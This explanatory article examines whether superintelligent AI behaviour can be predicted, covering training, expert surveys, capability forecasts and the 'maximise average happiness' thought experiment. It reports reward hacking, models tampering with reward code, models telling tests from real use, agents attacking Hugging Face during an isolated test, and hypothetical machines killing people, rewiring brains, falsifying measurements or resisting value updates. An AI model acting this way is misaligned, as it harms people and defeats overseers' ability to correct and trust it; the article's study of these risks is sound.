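# Whether superintelligent AI would behave as predicted

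## What predicting an AI system's behaviour means

Predicting the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means stating in advance something about what it will do or what will happen because of it. Engineers do this with most machines. A lift's designer, for example, works out how the brakes will respond before anyone rides in it. Many AI researchers doubt that people could do the same for a superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. They worry because safety measures mostly cover failures that somebody thought of, and a system that reasons better than its makers may find courses of action that none of them considered.

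### Superintelligence and the systems of 2026

Writers usually place superintelligence beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at a human level or above, but the exact threshold is a matter of convention. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, puts AGI at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that would outperform, on virtually every kind of task, groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to spend on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The problem of prediction already arises under a looser definition, which requires only that the system outperform the best individuals.

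Both senses require breadth. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, and AlphaFold, which works out the shapes of proteins, each excel in a single domain, so Genewein and colleagues do not count them as superintelligent. They also point out that a superintelligence would still be subject to physical and computational limits. A few predictions about it are therefore safe however intelligent it is, such as that it will not send a message faster than light.

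No superintelligent AI exists at the end of 2026, but the strongest current systems have helped to do things that no human had managed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The communities around Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, certified the result a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code, more than any human could take in, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Mathematicians can trust its conclusion even though nobody yet fully understands the proof, as the mathematician James Maynard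 noted, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

That is one domain, and Alpöge had steered the work towards a promising approach. The same generation of models does worse elsewhere. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer Zvi described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what its user wanted. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, and added that they might not.

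### Where the behaviour comes from

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network. This is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of these models into stages. In pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. The network predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. This repeats for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

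Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the training process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others. Sometimes the reward depends on the preferences of human raters. For mathematics or programming, it can depend on an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the code works.

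Last, developers connect the model to other software to make it an agent, a system that can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. This software gives the model a web browser, a memory, control of a computer, and a loop in which it plans, acts and takes in the result. Many current models also generate intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Nobody who trains an AI system writes a rule for what it will do when a customer wants a refund on a gift that somebody else bought. The developers choose the data and the rewards, and the behaviour comes from the weights that training produces. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that urges stopping short of AGI, contrasts this with ordinary software, which follows a list of instructions, but is too broad in concluding that AI systems are inherently unpredictable. Developers who fine-tune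 a model to answer in French can be fairly sure that it will, but they mostly cannot tell from the weights how it will handle a case they never gave it. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty, because a reward for code that passes its tests defines success without specifying how to achieve it.

### Four things one might predict

Whether a system is predictable depends on what someone is trying to predict. A passenger taking a taxi to the airport, for example, may be able to predict where the ride will end without being able to predict the route.

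- **The next action.** Will the driver turn left at the lights? A passenger who has never seen the city has no idea.
- **The outcome.** Will the taxi reach the airport? The same passenger can be nearly certain that it will.
- **The goal or disposition.** A driver who earns by the kilometre and likes money may take the long way round with a stranger in the back. Someone who knows this about the driver can expect it on roads neither of them has yet travelled.
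- **The rate of a rare behaviour.** An insurer cannot tell which driver will crash today, but can estimate how many in a thousand will crash this year.

An observer has Vingean uncertainty when they are confident of the outcome a more capable agent will reach but unsure what it will do to reach it. Chess programs are the usual example. But action prediction often fails simply because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they can give inconsistent outputs even when the input is identical. Weak models are unpredictable in this sense too, and such variation in their wording is rarely a concern.

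Researchers have recently begun trying to measure AI systems' dispositions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) separates capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. To place a model on a scale for, say, risk aversion, researchers give it a set of tasks. Each task has an interval, from a lower bound b_l to an upper bound b_u, for how much of the tendency it calls for. Advice on investing a pension, for example, calls for some caution, but not so much that the money is never invested. From the model's scores, researchers estimate its position on the scale, θ, by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed results most probable. They can also use written instructions to push the model to different levels, from −3 to +3, and check whether the estimate changes to match.

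*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that predictions of how well models would perform improved when they took into account propensities as well as capabilities. Its example is a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. Someone who knew only about the skill would expect good assignments, while someone who also knew about the bias would correctly expect consistently unfair ones, even if they couldn't predict the next assignment.

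Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. If each conversation independently carries a probability p of the behaviour, the chance that n test conversations show nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1/10,000 and n at 1,000, that is about 90 per cent, so a thousand tests will probably miss the problem. A developer would need roughly 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour even once, while a product that handles a million conversations a day would produce about a hundred cases daily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that current techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and the same report finds that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart.

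### Surprising and harmful are different things

So far nothing has depended on whether the behaviour is good or bad. That is a separate question, and all four combinations occur.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **People could foresee it** | A navigation program sends a driver down the fastest road | A staffing program with a known age bias keeps giving older workers the worse tasks |
| **People could not foresee it** | A game program wins with a move that no expert expected | A purchasing agent with orders to cut costs cancels an insurance policy that nobody thought to protect |

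A case can change rows when the kind of prediction changes. The game move was a surprise, although the win may have been easy to predict. A machine told to maximise human happiness might do terrible things, but this case belongs in the top row, strange as it is, because philosophers had described those things years before anyone built the machine.

Aguirre moves quickly between the rows and the columns when he asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. The taxi passenger cannot predict the turns but still chooses the destination. The passenger does need good reason to think the driver is going there, and Aguirre's argument is stronger on this point, because the makers of a superintelligence might lack such a reason. Unpredictability would then remove the warning of harm rather than cause the harm. Somebody who looks at the staffing program's record can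 see the pattern and fix it before next week's rota, but nobody gets that chance with the insurance policy until the policy is gone.

### Objectives, goals and the gap between them

Most arguments about what a superintelligence would do start from its goals, and they use several terms that are easy to confuse. An objective is the quantity that people build or train a system to increase, such as the share of parcels that a delivery program delivers on time. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For example, a student who wants to be a doctor may learn chemistry only to pass the entrance exam.

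Training can blur the two kinds of goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment with a simple game in which agents collect keys to open chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then reversed the ratio, and the agents still collected all the keys, although they could use only half of them. Keys seem to have become a goal in themselves rather than just a means of opening chests. Nobody could have known this from the training games alone, because an agent pursuing chests and an agent pursuing keys would have behaved the same way in them.

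This is a case of misalignment, a difference between what a system pursues or does and what its makers intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, traces misalignment to two sources. One is specification gaming, in which the system meets the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose, like a call centre worker who hangs up on difficult customers because the manager rewards short calls. When the objective is a training reward, this is usually called reward hacking. Zvi had this complaint about Astra, which he found very good at pursuing what an automated grader would mark highly, regardless of what the user meant. His complaint is a commentator's judgement from early use, not a measurement.

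The other source is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits the training data but is wrong in new situations. This can happen even when the objective contains no mistake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, which was what its makers wanted. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the makers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end.

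The two sources differ in how easily a forecaster can foresee them. Someone who read the call centre's bonus scheme carefully could have guessed what the staff would do, but would have found nothing wrong with the coin game's reward. The two sources can also combine. In one experiment that the DeepMind paper cites, models trained in settings where flattering the user was rewarded occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward.

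Distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people trained or observed a system and those it meets later, exposed the wrong goal in both games. A driving program trained on dry roads undergoes such a shift when it meets snow. In the games, researchers arranged the shift on purpose, in a toy world, and were there to watch. Outside such a world, the problem is that a system's behaviour in one domain may not determine what it will do in another, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows formally. Superintelligence would bring a large shift, because all the behaviour observed so far comes from weaker systems, which have fewer ways of getting what they pursue.

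## What AI researchers have feared and expected, from 1960 to 2026

### Wiener and Samuel

People began to argue in print about whether they could foresee what a learning machine would do when the best-known one played draughts. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science*. He warned that machines, as they learn, may develop unforeseen strategies fast enough to baffle their programmers.

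Wiener's main reason was that people think slowly. They can in principle criticise a machine's decisions, but by the time they understand what it is doing, the damage may be done. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. A machine that learned to win war games, for example, might pursue a victory on points even if the country lost everything it was fighting for.

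Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. His program adjusted its way of scoring positions as it played, and within hours it had learned to play better than he did. But he disagreed with Wiener. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's own, or followed from them by rules the programmer had laid down. He allowed that a program might one day change its own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but only after somebody had told it how to proceed.

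Wiener and Samuel were partly answering different questions. A short program for computing pi determines every digit it will print, yet its author can't tell you the billionth one without running it. So Samuel could be right about where a machine's behaviour comes from without helping anyone who has to predict it. His reply is also out of date in one respect, since nobody writes the rules that a modern trained network follows. Wiener's point about purpose is separate, since it doesn't depend on the machine doing anything unexpected. A careful reader of the war game's scoring rules could have seen the problem before anyone switched the machine on.

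### The AGI community and the "Scary Idea"

By 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was claiming that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unknowable. Most AI researchers of the time worked on narrow problems and had little reason to care. The people who did care found one another in the 2000s, largely through mailing lists. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ran one called SL4, and the researcher Ben Goertzel ran another on AGI. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute first aimed to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, but soon turned to how to make it safe. A series of AGI conferences, which Goertzel helped organise, began in Memphis in 2008.

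This was a small world whose members disagreed sharply. Goertzel had himself served as the institute's director of research when, in October 2010, he published a blog post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The idea was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably bring about the end of humanity. Goertzel complained that nobody had set out the argument properly, so he reconstructed it himself:

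1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might still drift into something that has no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it may improve itself so quickly that people cannot stop it.
4. Such a runaway process will probably end badly unless it starts from an AGI that its makers have proved to be friendly.

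He objected to each step. He said that nobody was proposing to pick a mind at random, since people would design an AGI and teach it. He doubted that values were so fragile, or that an AGI at about the human level would suddenly become far more intelligent. He did not claim that the danger was zero, but he doubted that a proof of friendliness was feasible, and thought that researchers would learn more about AGI ethics by building simple AGIs and experimenting with them.

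The first step is a strange forecast because it turns ignorance about what people will build into near-certainty about how it will behave. Goertzel was right to object, since language models are trained on human writing and are far from a random draw. But his remedy assumes that people can learn about advanced systems from experiments with simple ones, and the agents that kept collecting useless keys had passed every test their makers gave them until the game changed.

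Outsiders could not tell from such exchanges what the wider field believed. To find out, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* describes how some people were concerned while others dismissed the concern as science fiction. The respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached a high level of general ability.

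### Surveys of AI authors

The largest survey to ask directly about surprising behaviour took place in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in October 2025. One question asked how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Between 649 and 667 people answered for each trait, because most respondents saw only part of the questionnaire.

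Of these, 82.3 per cent thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69.1 per cent that they would frequently behave in ways that surprise humans. Respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely of the eleven traits, and the only one with a median answer below an even chance.

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The statement about surprise would be true if just one of twenty leading systems in 2043 regularly surprised people, so a respondent could answer "very likely" while expecting most AI systems to be predictable and dependable. Vingean uncertainty describes this kind of surprise, in which a system achieves a goal in an unexpected way, and it may be harmless. Game-playing programs had already found such ways by 2023, so it is perhaps odd that nearly a fifth of respondents did not call it likely. The low rating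 for power-seeking suggests that many researchers distinguished surprise from danger, although even a probability somewhat below one half would be high for such a trait.

A second question was whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, which might help people anticipate more of what it does. Only about 20 per cent of the 912 respondents thought this more likely than not. Grace and colleagues also asked about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's concern that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is close to Wiener's point about purpose. Fifty-four per cent called Russell's concern a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

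These answers may be unreliable. Only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, and Grace and colleagues note that expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116.

The answers about extinction have a similar problem. One group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Naming a cause seems to have made the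 outcome easier to imagine. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics from the project that runs the survey, points out that four versions of the extinction question produced similar medians. This shows that the concern did not depend on a single wording, but it does not make either figure a measurement of the risk.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covered 1,580 respondents, and about 10 per cent of those invited replied. The date by which respondents gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outdoing people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042, and the median answer to the general extinction question doubled to 10 per cent. Neither Portfolio nor the project's own announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives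 a result for the question about traits in 2043, so it is unclear whether agreement about surprising behaviour has grown or shrunk since 2023. The new sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues where the survey finds its respondents.

### How forecasts of capability have fared

Predictions about 2043 can't be checked yet, but many shorter-term forecasts can. These mostly concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a series of forecasts that were too low. In 2021, forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. In a follow-up contest for 2023, they underestimated progress again, and the AI experts were further off than the forecasters.

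Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict how far AI would advance over the next year, and the research institute Epoch AI later compared the median answers of 421 participants with what happened.

| What people forecast | Latest figure when the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
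| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

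Many participants had help with the FrontierMath forecast, which looks remarkably accurate. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of the 413 participants answered after that announcement. The participants also held unusual views about AI. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent. Even this group underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half.

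Their worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Based on the reasons some of them gave, Epoch AI suggests that they failed to extend the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Participants also gave a median chance of only 30 per cent that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for models helping someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which it did. That result alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 30 per cent chance happen quite often. But many participants had argued that models would not give meaningful help to non-experts, and Epoch AI judges that they were wrong.

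In 2026 AI progress again outpaced forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April. It asked what length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, the best AI system would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the increase expected by the end of the year had already happened.

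AI researchers may have been even further off about mathematics. Those surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Three years later, people were already using AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). How far off the forecast was depends on how hard those problems were and how much of the work people did themselves.

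### Why a forecast of conduct is harder to make

All of these errors were about capability, and they were easy to correct. Someone had chosen the quantity beforehand, and there was a past trend to extend. When the result came in, everyone could see how far off they had been and adjust their next guess. Even a forecaster who expected a score of 62 and saw 82 had been predicting the right quantity.

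Predictions about an AI's conduct may be wrong because nobody asked the right question. Someone who had predicted Cybench scores perfectly would have known how well AI agents could break into computers when a test told them to, but not that OpenAI's agents would attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test that was meant to keep them isolated. There was no earlier series of such attacks to extrapolate from, and no score was certain to reveal the tendency in advance.

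Errors in predicting what AI will be able to do still affect errors in predicting how it will behave, and vice versa. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that underestimates of progress leave safety researchers always catching up. If a system becomes able to do something three years earlier than expected, people have three fewer years to find out whether it is inclined to do it. A correct forecast of ability also narrows down how a system might behave, because it rules out actions the system can't perform, such as hacking by a model that lacks the skill.

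### What researchers said in 2026

Public warnings from inside AI companies became much more frequent in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Los Angeles Times, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to build systems they cannot fully control or understand. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

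Most of these statements are about harm, but Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, spoke more directly about prediction. He told the BBC, "We don't know what's going to happen," according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, then said that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". People who must act under uncertainty need some number to act on, so the two remarks don't quite contradict each other. But his figure mostly reflects how worried he is, and it would be a mistake to treat it like an insurer's estimate of car crashes.

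Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite position on what people can know. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his colleague Nate Soares argue that engineers cannot inspect a neural network's plans, because the network is grown through training rather than designed. Yet they claim to know that superintelligence would kill everyone, even though they cannot predict the steps, much as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without foreseeing the moves. But the beginner relies on the champion's record and on knowing that the champion wants to win, whereas superintelligence has no record and its goals are what is in dispute.

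The non-profit Palisade Research also interviewed twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on video. The Czech site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10 per cent. Palisade admits that the group is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to accept.

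Broader samples of researchers tend to worry about things other than existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers. In answer to an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk, according to Portfolio. A researcher can still think a catastrophe fairly likely while worrying more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also found false information among the five most severe harms they expected within five years, along with weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. People can name these dangers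 in advance, so the experts' fears are only partly about what can't be foreseen.

In the 2023 survey of AI authors, 55 per cent of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstanding AI research. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 37.9 per cent named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. Fewer named machines that pursue the wrong goals. Nearly 70 per cent thought that superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough. Samuel would have liked the answer about malicious use, since it puts the dangerous intentions in people. But the poll is small, and past capability forecasts give some reason to be wary of experts who think a milestone is far off.

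Others accept that nobody can foresee what advanced AI will do, but think that people will have time to react. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt it and slower to trust it with anything important. A hospital, for instance, would watch how a system behaved on routine paperwork for years before letting it prescribe drugs. This is a good reason to expect many surprises to be small, but it is less reassuring about surprises that happen inside an AI company, as the attack on Hugging Face did, before any customer has decided whether to trust the system.

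## A machine told to maximise average human happiness

To illustrate Wiener's point about purpose, suppose that people build a superintelligence and give it a single objective, to make average human happiness as high as possible. Some governments already publish the average happiness their citizens report. Although the objective sounds kind, writers on AI have used it and similar ones for more than twenty years as examples of what not to ask for, because some of the surest ways to achieve it are horrible.

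### The arithmetic

Write h₁ for the happiness of the first person, h₂ for that of the second, and so on up to hₙ for the last of n people. The objective, H, is the sum of everyone's happiness divided by the number of people:

H = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Happiness has no agreed unit, so suppose for now that everyone's happiness lies on a scale from 0 to 10 and that the machine can measure it perfectly. Five people are at 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2, which gives an average of 6. If the two unhappiest people die, the average rises to 8, although none of the other three is happier.

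The same thing happens with almost any set of numbers. Removing one person with happiness h from a group of n changes the average from H to H + (H − h)/(n − 1), so the average rises whenever h is below H. Unless everyone is equally happy, somebody is below the average, so the machine can keep raising it through deaths until only the happiest are left. With these five people, the average goes from 6 to 7, 8, 8.5 and then 9.

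A death has the same effect on average happiness as raising the person who died to the average of everyone else. Suppose one person in a group of five has a happiness of 2 and the other four average 7. If a doctor treats that person and their happiness rises to 7, the group's average becomes 7. If the person dies instead, the average of the remaining four is also 7.

| What the machine does | Happiness afterwards | Average |
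|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9, 8, 7, 4, 2 | 6 |
| Gets the unhappiest person good medical treatment | 9, 8, 7, 4, 7 | 7 |
| Kills the unhappiest person | 9, 8, 7, 4 | 7 |
| Kills the two unhappiest | 9, 8, 7 | 8 |
| Creates five people who are always at 10 | 9, 8, 7, 4, 2 and five 10s | 8 |
| Kills everyone but the happiest | 9 | 9 |
| Alters all five brains | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Overwrites the measurements | 9, 8, 7, 4, 2, recorded as five 10s | 10 on record |

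Apart from providing the medical treatment, the machine can also raise the average by changing who is counted, either by killing people or by creating new ones. Grief would offset some of the gain from the two deaths, but they would lower the average only if the three survivors lost more than two points each, on average. A machine that could predict grief might therefore kill people with no family, or hide the killings.

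The machine can also change people's brains so that they feel happy whatever their lives are like. On a scale that stops at 10, this works better than killing, which can't take the average above 9. A machine that could do either would have no reason to prefer killing unless it was much easier.

Or it can change the measurement. A machine can't observe happiness directly, so its makers would have to define H through something it can observe, such as a questionnaire or a brain scan. *AI risk*, an introductory essay on the dangers of AI, considers two such definitions. If surveys measure happiness, the machine might publicly execute anyone who reports being unhappy. If a chemical in the brain measures it, the machine might forcibly inject everyone with the chemical. The essay calls these the most efficient methods, which is doubtful, since a machine with access to the survey results could edit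 them. But it is right that the choice of measure affects which methods will work.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's criticism

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed building machines that value human happiness and gave an early warning about this objective. He argued against controlling superintelligent machines with laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because laws are always ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to give machines something like an emotion. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently build this ability into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and human unhappiness would discourage it.

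Hibbard added that people should not reduce a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because this might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother's love, since a mother values each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed. His warning covers changes to who is counted in the average, but not changes to people's brains or faces, which his proposal was vulnerable to.

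Yudkowsky made this criticism on the SL4 mailing list in May 2003, in a passage that Hibbard quoted in his reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He wrote that a euphoria drug would satisfy Hibbard's objective, and so would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. His more important point, though it got less attention than the mannequins, was that the design would appear to work until the machine had the power to replace people with mannequins. Its makers would see it cheer people up in the ordinary way, conclude that it cared about them, and learn otherwise only when it was too powerful to stop.

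By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's recogniser built in would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Magical Categories*, and in a 2011 paper he gave two answers. The first was that even a million training pictures might contain no molecular smiley face, so the rule the machine learned from them might not exclude one. The second was that if the rule did exclude smiley faces, the machine would instead make as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

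Hibbard was right that the smiley faces depend on a poor recogniser, and anyone able to build a superintelligence could probably build a good one. But Yudkowsky's second answer doesn't depend on the machine misclassifying anything. A better recogniser changes what the machine makes, but the machine still has reason to make as much of it as possible.

Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was criticising an idea Hibbard had already replaced. In a message of June 2006 headed *Re: Two draft papers*, he quoted a design from 2004 with two sets of learning processes. The first would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. The second would learn how to act, with the recognised happiness as its reward. Because the recogniser is no longer frozen, people could correct the machine if it began to count mannequins as people.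 The design helps less against the euphoria drug, because people under its influence might agree that they were happy.

### Jars, drips and electrodes

Other writers soon gave examples that involved real people instead of smiley faces. Luke Muehlhauser, who then led MIRI, wrote in an FAQ published by the institute that a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness might find it easier to rewire people so that they were "happiest when sitting quietly in jars" than to build a utopia for people as they are. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip.

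In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general pattern perverse instantiation, in which a machine satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. A machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their facial muscles in a grin. If its makers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it might implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Specification gaming is the same pattern in systems that people have built.

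Bostrom's sequence of examples is more persuasive than any single one. Anyone can think of a rule against drips once someone has mentioned them, but it is hard to write an objective that needs no further rules of this kind. Hibbard's later work is a serious attempt to write one.

### Repairing the formula

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) accepted that his 2001 proposal might cause machines to alter humans to express more happiness. He illustrated this with a machine that is rewarded for helping a man, then operates on the man's brain so that the reward arrives whether or not it helps him. In the book's replacement design, a machine builds a detailed model of each person, has these modelled people rate possible futures from 0 to 1, and acts to maximise the average rating. Because this is still an average, Hibbard had to block the unintended ways of raising it one at a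 time.

Hibbard removes the reward for killing by keeping the dead in the calculation and counting them as zero. With the five people above, killing the two unhappiest now gives 24/5, or 4.8, which is worse than the original 6. But this works only if nobody's happiness is below zero. If the unhappiest person were in so much pain that they were at −3 instead of 2, the average of the five would be 5, and it would rise to 5.6 if that person died. Hibbard's ratings can't go below 0, so this can't happen in his design. The drawback is that a person who rates a future at 0 counts the same as a dead person. Their death then doesn't lower the average the machine can achieve, unless the machine could have improved their life.

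Hibbard counts only people who are alive when the machine decides, to stop it from creating people who are easy to please. He prevents the brain surgery by having people judge the future with the values they hold now. A woman might rate life in a jar at 0 before the operation and at 1 after it, and the machine has to use the earlier rating.

Taken strictly, this would let the people alive at one moment rule over everyone who came later. Hibbard thinks that would be a catastrophe, and asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. His machine must therefore relearn people's values from time to time and update its list, with the people already on the list judging who else is human. But a machine maximising today's ratings has a reason to prevent the update, because afterwards it would maximise something else. Hibbard recognises this problem too,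 and proposes a further design to deal with it, in which the machine models itself.

Another fix would be to maximise the happiness of the unhappiest person instead of the average, an idea Hibbard takes from the philosopher John Rawls. For the five people this figure is 2, and killing that person raises it to 4. Counting the dead as zero removes the incentive to kill, but then the figure stays at zero after the first death, whatever the machine does for everyone else. Hibbard settles on a compromise that gives more weight to improvements for people with low ratings. He gives no exact formula, but averaging the square roots of people's scores would have this effect. On the scale from 0 to 10, raising someone from 2 to 3 would add 0.32 to the sum, while raising someone from 8 to 9 would add only 0.17.

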